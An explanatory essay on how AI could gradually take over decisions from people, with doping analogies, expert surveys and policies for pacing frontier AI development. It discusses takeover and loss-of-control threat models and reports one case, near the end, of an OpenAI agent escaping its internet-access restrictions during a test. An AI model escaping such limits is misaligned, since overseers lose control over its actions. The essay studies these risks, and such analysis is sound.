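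If AI can do the work of employees, officials and soldiers, institutions no longer need people to do it. This change could begin before AI can do the whole job. Students may avoid a profession they expect AI to take over, and firms may stop training juniors for it, which would leave fewer people able to do the work by the time AI can do all of it.

Competition then favours the firms and states that rely on people least. Kulveit and colleagues quote MacInnes and others, who write in a 2024 article on states that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

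The last part of the argument is that problems in the economy can spread to the state and culture. Companies can use their profits to change laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. If AI makes companies richer and workers poorer, companies can spend more on lobbying, while workers have fewer resources to oppose them. The state and culture can sometimes correct the economy, as when a government regulates an industry, but they face their own pressures to replace people, so we can't rely on either to fix the others.

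People could lose influence in this way and still live well. Kulveit and colleagues compare this outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence over the states they live in. In a worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities.

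Ordinary people may have less influence to lose than the argument assumes. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions and found that average citizens had little influence of their own once they accounted for what the rich and organised interest groups wanted. If the finding is right, ordinary people would also have less power to stop the loss.

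### A state that lives on AI profits

A government could stop needing its citizens for tax revenue even while they grow richer. Suppose a country taxes wages at 30 percent and profits at 20 percent. AI then triples national income, but most of that income goes to the firms that own the AI. The figures are invented and are in billions of dollars a year.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 200 |
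| Profits | 400 | 2,800 |
| Tax on wages | 180 | 60 |
| Tax on profits | 80 | 560 |
| Total tax | 260 | 620 |
| Share of tax that comes from wages | 69% | 10% |
| Tax lost in a one-month general strike | 22 (8%) | 5 (1%) |

The last row assumes that a general strike once stopped almost all production, but that AI firms now keep running during one. The share of the government's income that strikers can threaten falls from a twelfth to less than a hundredth. The government also has less to gain from schools, hospitals or anything else that makes people more productive.

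Suppose the government shares the new wealth by paying people 300 a year. With the payments, workers' income after tax rises from 420 to 440, and the government still has 320 left, more than it used to collect in total. Everyone seems better off, but people now need the government's payments more than the government needs their taxes, and a future government could threaten to stop the payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people who use the state to make up for their lost economic power come to depend on it more.

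Their real-world comparison is the *rentier state*, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. Because its government taxes people lightly and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, it can more easily ignore everyone else. The evidence on this is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil did not make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. So a government that no longer needs its people's taxes does not have to turn against them, particularly if strong institutions are already in place. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, offices and army, and no oil state has been able to do without people altogether.

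### Self-reinforcing dependence

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how widespread reliance on AI could reinforce itself. AI systems first write emails, then run projects, and later manage whole departments and supply chains. As these systems speed up business, people need more AI to keep up with the AI that others already use.

Suppose a buyer for a supermarket chain compares 40 suppliers' offers a day and spends ten minutes on each. The suppliers then adopt AI systems that revise every offer hourly. She now has 90 seconds for each of the 320 offers she receives in an eight-hour day, so her employer gives the job to an AI system too. That system places orders within seconds, which creates the same problem for any supplier that still has people answering orders. Nobody at these firms wanted to remove people from purchasing, and each firm had a sensible reason for what it did.

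After some years, the handovers become very hard to reverse. Hendrycks and colleagues compare dependence on AI to dependence on power grids, which nobody can shut down without enormous harm. People would also have lost the skills to take over. A country that removed AI from its military would be exposed to countries that had not. In this way, control could pass to AI through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions".

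Other researchers had described similar futures earlier. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which AI makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. Reported crime is easier to measure than actual safety, for example, so a police force with powerful AI might reduce the number of reports without making anyone safer. In 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described companies that automate to work faster and then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals are faster too. Eventually such companies could supply one another in a closed loop, which they call a "production web", and would have no commercial reason to look after people. In 2024 Critch estimated a 50 percent chance that people gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction, though many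 other researchers would put it far lower.

An automated firm benefits when the firms it trades with automate too, so it prefers automated partners, and each new adopter makes automation more attractive to the next. This self-reinforcing dependence could spread delegation even among firms that do not compete with one another. The drug cases have no parallel, since a cyclist on EPO did not benefit when his rivals also took it.

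### Which steps do the drug cases support?

The drug cases are evidence for the early steps of this argument but not for the later ones.

| Step | Evidence from the drug cases |
|---|---|
| Rivalry makes people adopt an aid they would rather avoid | Supported by cycling in the 1990s, but most office workers and students abstained |
| Limits on important decisions erode | Some support: the RAF soon dropped its limit on Benzedrine for decision-makers, though mainly because of fatigue and losses |
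| Institutions stop needing people | None, because a drug works only if a person takes it |
| Lost influence in one domain weakens it in others | Almost none: East Germany corrupted its own testing laboratory, but officials did that and the drugs did not |
| The loss becomes permanent | None, and several institutions reversed course |

No army or sport lost the ability to govern itself because of stimulants or steroids. Germany restricted Pervitin in the middle of a war, the US Air Force stopped using go pills for several years, and cycling introduced the blood passport after more than a decade of EPO. These institutions did not always enforce their rules well, but the authority to make the rules stayed with people who were not under the influence of the drug or did not depend on it. Competitive pressure to use an aid can therefore be intense and harmful without anyone losing the power to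 restrict it. Anyone who expects a permanent loss of control to AI has to identify a relevant difference between AI and drugs.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends most on the replacement of people. Airmen on Benzedrine had not been replaced, and could still refuse to fly, complain to their doctors and vote after the war. The survival of those institutions is therefore only weak evidence against the argument, since it did not test what happens when people are replaced.

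The drug cases can change the overall conclusion only a little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose someone believes there is a 60 percent chance that pressure will make institutions hand over their important decisions, and gives each of the three later steps a 50 percent chance if the step before it has happened. The chance of the whole sequence is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5 percent. If the history of doping convinced her that the first step was 90 percent likely, the total would rise only to about 11 percent. The numbers are arbitrary, and people could lose control in other ways, but most of her uncertainty would come from the later steps, on which the drug cases provide no evidence.

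### Can people take the decisions back?

One objection is that people who delegate a decision have not lost power if they can take it back. A company's owners delegate almost everything to managers and can still dismiss them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count people as permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence over the future of civilisation and every realistic way of regaining it. Even extensive delegation falls short of that as long as people can overrule or replace the AI systems, or change the rules the systems operate under. Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that a claim of permanence needs its own evidence, beyond evidence that people have little influence today.

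They are right about this, and nobody has such evidence about AI. But a right to take decisions back may be useless to anyone who has to exercise it alone. Suppose 100 firms let AI run their purchasing and come to regret it, because the arrangement does each firm 3 points of harm a year. If all the other firms return to human buyers, it costs a firm only 1 a year to do the same. If none of them does, it costs 8, because its buyers can't keep up with automated suppliers. If *x* is the share of other firms that still use AI and the cost rises steadily with it, returning to human buyers costs

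1 + 7*x*.

This is less than 3 only when *x* is below 2/7, or about 29 percent. Every firm can revoke the decision, but none does, because a single firm gains by going back only if more than 71 percent of the other firms have already gone back.

This is an assurance game in which everyone has already settled on the worse outcome, and a law that moved all the firms at once would solve it. Human control over the AI systems would then be lost for good only if people could no longer pass and enforce such a law. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to fear this, such as lobbying by AI companies and laws so complicated that only AI can interpret them. Yet in their example of tobacco, many governments eventually overcame decades of lobbying, taxing cigarettes heavily and banning smoking in public places. Millions of people died before that happened, and the tobacco industry never became as important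 to governments as AI might. People who disagree about whether the loss of control would be permanent seem to disagree mainly about whether governments can keep restricting an industry they depend on.

### Do owners and voters keep control?

AI systems cannot legally vote or own property. Even if AI does all the work, people will own the companies and elect the governments, so it may seem that people will remain in charge.

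Kulveit and colleagues reply with an argument from the researcher Beren Millidge, who notes that England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and legal power and still lost ground to entrepreneurs. This is better evidence that some people could lose power than that everyone could, because the aristocrats lost influence to other people and many stayed rich. Someone who owns land or a house but no shares in AI companies might be in a similar position, while the owners of those companies would be more like the entrepreneurs. The example suggests that AI could concentrate power in fewer hands, which is also a serious danger.

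More generally, legal authority has to be put into practice. A minister may sign every law and a shareholder may approve every budget, but if AI systems draft the options, predict the results and carry out the decision, their approval may change very little. The analyst who signs whatever her system proposes is in the same position on a smaller scale. Owners also rely on courts and police to enforce their rights. If AI ran those too, owners would be relying on AI systems to keep respecting their property when people were no longer needed to protect it.

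Formal authority still has some value. A shareholder who rarely intervenes can do so when something goes badly wrong, and managers who know this behave differently. But this protection works only if owners and voters can recognise a bad decision and find a person or system that will carry out a different one.

### Would well-aligned AI make people more powerful?

AI might also increase people's influence. An AI system is *aligned* with someone if it reliably does what that person wants. A citizen with a well-aligned assistant could understand a 900-page bill, find the clause that affects her and write to her representative about it in an afternoon. Workers could negotiate with an employer on more equal terms, and thousands of people who wanted the same rule could find one another and agree on a text. Well-aligned systems could also warn people when they were heading towards an outcome nobody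 wanted. On this view, Kulveit and colleagues overlook AI's ability to help people organise as well as replace them.

They suggest AI "delegates" that would represent people's interests, but they doubt that aligning individual systems would be enough. Each system could do exactly what its user asked while the overall result got worse for everyone. The supermarket's purchasing system was perfectly aligned with the supermarket. If a company profits from employing fewer people, a system better aligned with the company helps it employ fewer people.

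Much therefore depends on who has the better AI. If citizens' assistants are about as capable as those of companies and ministries, AI could well strengthen public control. It probably won't if the best systems work only for large organisations, or if citizens' assistants come from the companies citizens want to regulate. Even an excellent assistant cannot restore the bargaining power workers had because employers needed them. It could only help workers use the power they still had, such as their votes.

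### How strong is competition between institutions?

The argument also assumes that institutions will fall behind their competitors if they keep people in charge. In the drug cases, abstainers were often only slightly worse off. The RAF kept its ban on Benzedrine for two years after learning about Pervitin, US Navy pilots managed almost entirely on coffee, and office workers who gave up stimulants seem to have carried on working. States are even freer than firms to forgo a competitive advantage. Conquest has been rare since 1945, and rich countries have survived despite paying for long holidays and generous pensions for decades.

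Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, took an intermediate position in a 2015 article that Kulveit and colleagues cite. He argued that people and institutions can make uncompetitive choices for a while, but that economic and military competition limits large-scale outcomes over time.

How long an institution can keep people in charge depends on how much it loses by doing so. Suppose two countries have economies of equal size. One automates freely and grows by 3 percent a year, while the other keeps people in charge and grows by 2 percent. After ten years, the cautious country's economy is about 9 percent smaller than its rival's, a gap most voters would hardly notice. But if full automation brought growth of 12 percent a year, the cautious country's economy would be about 61 percent smaller after ten years, and its government might well worry about its security.

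The gap currently looks closer to the first case. For example, AI has greatly increased how much code developers write but has had much less effect on how much software people use. A growth gap of ten percentage points would require AI that could do most jobs with little human help, and even that economy might not grow so fast. So critics are probably right that competition is too weak today to force most institutions to give up control. That may not last, because keeping people in charge becomes a greater competitive disadvantage as AI improves.

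### What do experts expect?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent survey of expert opinion. It used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. They considered 24 risks over the next five years but rated the severity of only those they felt they knew well. One risk was "loss of human agency and autonomy", meaning that people delegate key decisions to AI or that AI's decisions reduce human control. Of the experts, 127 had expertise in this risk.

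They estimated how likely each risk was to cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. The average estimate was at least 5 percent for every risk and above 10 percent for only five. Loss of agency was not among those five, so its average estimate was between about 5 and 10 percent. It was also not among the five risks with the highest expected severity if nobody took extra precautions.

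Two related risks did make that list of five:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without extra precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 18.0% | 11% |

The experts seem to have thought that practical measures could do more about racing than about the concentration of power. However, a different group rated each risk, and the 95 percent confidence intervals for the two figures in the middle column are wide, at roughly 12 to 22 percent and 12 to 25 percent.

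None of these figures is an estimate of permanent disempowerment. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or a global collapse of democracy. The experts' comments suggest that they had very different events in mind when they rated loss of agency, so an average of their ratings does not describe any single outcome. One mentioned suicides among people who rely on AI for emotional support. Another cited gradual disempowerment in giving a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, or 5 percent with precautions. A third feared that people would come to depend so heavily on millions of AI agents that they could not "just turn it off".

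Saeri and colleagues add that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The 2030 time limit, however, lowers the estimates, since a gradual loss of influence might have barely begun by then. The survey is good evidence that many specialists take the problem seriously, but it is not a reliable guide to how likely the problem is.

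### Handing over power by choice

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever willingly give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than any human. On 25 November Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do this and in many cases should. The article also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, both spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic.

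Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report. All three companies compete for customers and political support, so each had an interest in appearing more responsible than the others.

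Some voluntary handovers are easy to defend, such as letting a car drive itself if it injures fewer people than human drivers do. People who choose this freely are not being forced into it by competition. Handing over government is much harder to justify, because a mistake could remove the means of correcting it. The handover would also bind people who had not agreed to it, including those not yet born.

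Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is clear for a single car but becomes less clear as the tasks add up. An AI system that drafts a benefits rule, another that estimates its cost and a third that decides who qualifies each complete a task, but together they do much of what a government does. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence in this way, without anyone proposing that AI should govern.

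Wang's position raises a different difficulty. He co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Hendrycks and one other colleague. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that competition could put "effective control in the hands of AIs" without anyone intending to surrender it. If that warning is right, a company leader's sincere wish to keep humans in charge is not enough, because acting on it may mean losing ground to rivals. People who hand over power reluctantly could then end up with the same arrangements as people who do so gladly. To tell them apart, we would have to ask whether they would still hand over the decision if all their rivals were bound to keep theirs.

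## Could a race to hand decisions to AI be slowed?

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies asked for help in slowing one of these races in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,386 signatures. They warned that AI research could soon run largely on AI and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. OpenAI itself endorsed the letter in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

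The letter is the closest thing in AI to the hockey players' secret ballots on helmets, but it is weaker evidence that people want a binding rule. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories asked for tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary", and someone can want those tools without wanting to use them. The signatories also signed in public, and employees who disagreed had no way to vote against the letter.

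Most current proposals concern delegating AI development to AI. If AI models build better models with little human help, a process called *recursive self-improvement*, a small lead could grow quickly. Rules on loans, medical treatment and the use of force instead reserve certain decisions for people.

### Making it less valuable to be first

Cycling's 50 percent rule once capped what a rider could gain from EPO. A waiting period could similarly limit what developers gain from using AI in AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that developers wait before using a much more capable model to help build later ones. He suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen.

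How a mandatory waiting period affects rivals depends on its wording. Suppose one developer finishes a new model 45 days before its rival finishes an equally good one. Without a rule, the leader is the only one of the two with the new model's help in its research for those 45 days. If both have to wait 60 days before using their models, the rule delays them equally and the leader still starts 45 days earlier. But if the wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, the rival's model may be exempt because it matches one that already exists. The rival could then use its model from day 45, while the leader would have to wait until day 60, so finishing first would be a disadvantage.

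Anthropic has adopted the narrower wording in its own trial. For 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the commitment and considers it hopelessly small. A law with the same wording would tempt developers to understate what their models can do. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, therefore suggests penalising a developer that wrongly says a model is exempt.

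Another option is to limit how much computing power companies use to make models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping this at 15 percent of each company's total. In the paper's example, a company now uses 64 percent, so it would have to cut such research by about three-quarters. It could use the freed chips to serve customers or study safety, so complying would cost it less than a shutdown would.

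The estimates below of how much time these measures would gain come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Larsen and Dean, or from other researchers who ran its model. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's estimates for waiting periods, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports the other researchers' results.

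| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 percent cap on computing power | Very rapid progress driven by AI itself | about a year | Larsen and Dean |

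The estimates assume that developers apply the rule to every new model. A delay can exceed the wait because each model helps to build the next, so starting late with one also delays later ones. The delay is still only a few months because researchers can keep using their previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei hoped in September that pacing would provide "even an extra year or two", and in these estimates only the cap on computing power comes close.

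The dates in such models depend heavily on a few assumptions. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the group's model so that AI improves more slowly at judging which research has real value. With that change, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. The estimates are therefore more useful for ranking the measures than for predicting how many days of delay each would produce.

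### Making it more expensive to rush

Prescription rules kept some students from taking study drugs by making the drugs hard to get. Safety requirements could similarly make training or deploying a powerful model slower and more expensive. Amodei wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally. Under his proposal, government agencies or licensed organisations would also test the model, and outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a release or a training run if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

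Some developers already bear such costs voluntarily. OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. As long as only OpenAI pays this, it is at a disadvantage. A law could make its rivals pay too. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing some kinds of frontier training.

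David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, while the makers of many small custom models cannot (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If testing cost $5 million per model, for example, it would take 0.05% of revenue from a company with $10 billion a year, but 25% from a start-up with $20 million.

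Sacks is right about fixed costs, but a law could exempt weaker models, as annawang's proposal does by setting a minimum level of capability. The exemption would carry some risk because people can download small models and remove their safeguards. Amodei also says that federal law should leave states free to be stricter in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company writing rules for its own benefit would probably want the opposite. His company still has a lot at stake, since it went public less than two weeks before he published the essay. The journalist Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, supports regulation but warns against leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

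*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer on 4 December 2026, describes three major proposals, none of which Congress has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Not law |
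| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Puts government evaluators inside companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills it has not passed by then lapse. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it early in 2027, they would begin in the second half of 2028. That would be in time if ronbodkin's date is right. It would be too late if AI surpasses human AI researchers in 2027, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts will happen unless developers deliberately slow down.

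### What could an auditor check?

Anti-doping controls work best when a drug leaves traces, as EPO does in a rider's blood. Training a frontier model leaves traces too, because it occupies thousands of expensive chips and uses a lot of electricity. Larsen and Dean want companies to regularly disclose how they use their computing power and have an independent auditor verify the figures. The auditor would still have to decide what counts as research on capabilities. Experiments meant to make a model more reliable can also make it more capable, so a company could label them as safety work.

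annawang describes a way to check waiting periods. The developer computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and files it with an auditor. If the developer changes the weights, the fingerprint changes. The auditor never needs to see the model, only to confirm that any model the company's researchers use matches a fingerprint filed long enough ago. This would catch a company that used a registered model too early. It would not by itself reveal a model that the company had never registered, so the auditor would also need to know what was running on the chips.

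On 29 September 2026, six of the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord calls for internal controls, monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. It is voluntary but "morally binding", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

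In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start a month before they have standards to audit against. The companies choose their own auditors, who may hesitate to upset a customer. Because the agreement is voluntary, a company that fails an audit mainly risks embarrassment, a small penalty that would deter little even if violations were likely to be detected.

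Evaluators inside the companies could see more than an auditor who reads reports, and could hear from worried staff. But they would struggle to judge how much control people still have over the research. A manager's approval can look the same in the records whether the manager considered alternatives or signed without reading.

### Rules that reserve decisions to people

Some rules directly limit delegation to AI by requiring human judgment, including California's on health insurers, Europe's on automated credit decisions and the Pentagon's on autonomous weapons. Competition can weaken these rules even if nobody repeals them, because a company can save money by having people sign off on the AI's decisions without carefully judging them.

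Suppose the law requires a loan officer to approve every refusal, and a lender refuses 600 applications a day. At 15 minutes each, the reviews take 150 hours a day, or about 19 officers working eight hours. At one minute each, two officers are enough, so the lender saves 17 salaries and can still show a human signature on every file. A competitor that reviews its cases properly has to charge more or earn less.

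Ben Green, who ran the experiment with Chen on pretrial decisions, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded in 2022 that people generally cannot do the job these policies give them, and that the policies can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. Green proposes that agencies show evidence that their form of human oversight works before they use an algorithm. Organisations usually adopt the system first and then look for someone to supervise it.

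An auditor can test human review better by planting errors than by counting how often reviewers overrule the system, because a reviewer who never disagrees may be inattentive or may have an excellent system. If the auditor slips 50 wrong recommendations into a loan officer's queue and the officer catches five, the review is mostly a formality. Airports already test their staff this way, using software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. A lender could easily do the same and correct the planted cases before they reached a customer. An army could do it safely only in exercises, where officers may be more careful than in a war.

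Another safeguard is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the system's. An auditor can then inspect these records, though a hurried reviewer may write the same thing every time. In an experiment published in 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that designs like this, which force people to think before accepting advice, reduced over-reliance on AI. But people liked the most effective designs least, so a company competing for users or trying to save staff time is unlikely to adopt them.

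Of the three areas, medicine seems best protected. Doctors can lose their licences, and Californians can ask independent doctors to review an insurer's refusal, which creates a record of the insurer's mistakes. A refused borrower can apply elsewhere but may never learn why the first lender said no. Rules on the use of force are the easiest to weaken in practice, because the records are secret, the people harmed by a mistake can't appeal, and commanders can always cite the need for speed.

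### Can one company reassure the others?

If AI developers are in an assurance game, public commitments might reassure them the way drug tests can reassure clean athletes. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, although agreement could be difficult. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which promises are not enough. Amodei seems to agree, since he argues that only a law can make every company comply.

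Anthropic has nevertheless slowed one part of its work on its own. In November it announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei would extend the delay if necessary.

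Lifland's group estimated that this six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The main reason is that Anthropic's other research would continue. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the new model would have made that research 6 percent faster. Going without it for 42 days would then set the research back by 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half days. When pretraining begins, it can also include whatever the researchers learned during the delay.

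Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The two figures measure different things. Anthropic's next release may well reach customers six weeks late, which could lose it sales, even if its research has hardly slowed. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay. He also prefers the 14-day wait, which would slow progress more if Anthropic kept it up and would give developers practice with a rule they might all need later.

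The estimate doesn't account for what Anthropic does with the six weeks or whether the delay makes other companies more willing to slow down. If Anthropic used the time to protect its weights better, a rival would find it harder to steal a model and catch up. Amodei believes that good examples spread. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company has to race to lead by example, which pushes its rivals to race as well.

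So far there is little sign that one company's pause leads others to pause. When OpenAI halted some training for two weeks in the summer, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, leaders at OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for shared limits or a global agreement, but VandeHei and Allen do not mention a matching delay by either. These are only two cases, and companies may take longer than a few days to respond.

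On 20 September, one of OpenAI's AI agents got past the restrictions on its internet access during a test and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tried to break the repaired system (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). The company later said the pause had ended on 1 October. The pause was shorter than Anthropic's delay, but OpenAI's researchers could not use those models at all. If their work had depended entirely on the models, the company would have lost 11 days of progress, several times the estimate for Anthropic. But OpenAI had a strong reason of its own to stop, because another escape could have damaged its business. The pause is therefore better evidence that a company will stop after an accident than that it will give up an advantage to reassure its rivals.

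Rivals also need to know that a pause is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and was about to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Whistleblowers help, but audited records of computing power would reassure rivals more.

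A third commenter explained why a worried company might still refuse to stop alone. Suppose Anthropic thinks things have an 80 percent chance of going well if it moves quickly, but only 60 percent if a less careful rival gets there first. It would then expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. But if every company considers itself the most careful, they can all reason this way and keep racing, even if they would all prefer a slower race. Only one of them could be right about being the most careful, and its rivals have no reason to accept its opinion of itself.

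### The case against slowing down

A slower pace could lead to more deaths. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. If advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, a 126-day delay would mean about 3.5 million more deaths, or roughly 0.04 percent of the world's population. On this count alone, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.04 percentage points. That is an easy choice for people who think the risk is large and that extra time would reduce it, but not for those who doubt that a few months would make AI any safer.

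A short pause would do much more harm if it turned into a long one. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on a wave of investment that would be hard to restart after a pause, so people might never develop superintelligence, an outcome wolajacy considers worse than a moderate risk of catastrophe. Investors have lost interest in AI before. But the argument is weaker against waiting periods and limits on research than against a full stop, because companies could keep selling their existing models.

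A rule that slows some developers can also help competitors who ignore it. Amodei puts American developers at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones in most cases. If China did not slow down at all, a delay of 126 days would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead, and a delay of a year would use up all of it. This is one reason he opposes a pause and wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) answers that China would slow down too, because the American models available for its companies to copy would be less capable and there would be less to steal. This seems partly right, but it becomes less true as Chinese developers make more of their own discoveries.

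The measures that would gain the most time are the hardest for one country to adopt alone. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far more than the American lead allows, so he wants an agreement with China. He would pause research as soon as possible to show that the United States was serious. The White House has so far moved towards a much smaller measure, a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

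Slowing AI could also concentrate power. An agency that can block a training run could favour companies that please the government, which has already barred Anthropic from military work for refusing some uses of its models. Amodei proposes a defined legal process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but officials would still have to judge risks that nobody can measure well. Developers could also gain power if they kept their best models from the public while using them internally, because their capabilities would move further ahead of everyone else's. A waiting period on research avoids part of this problem, because the developer can still release its current model to the public during the wait.
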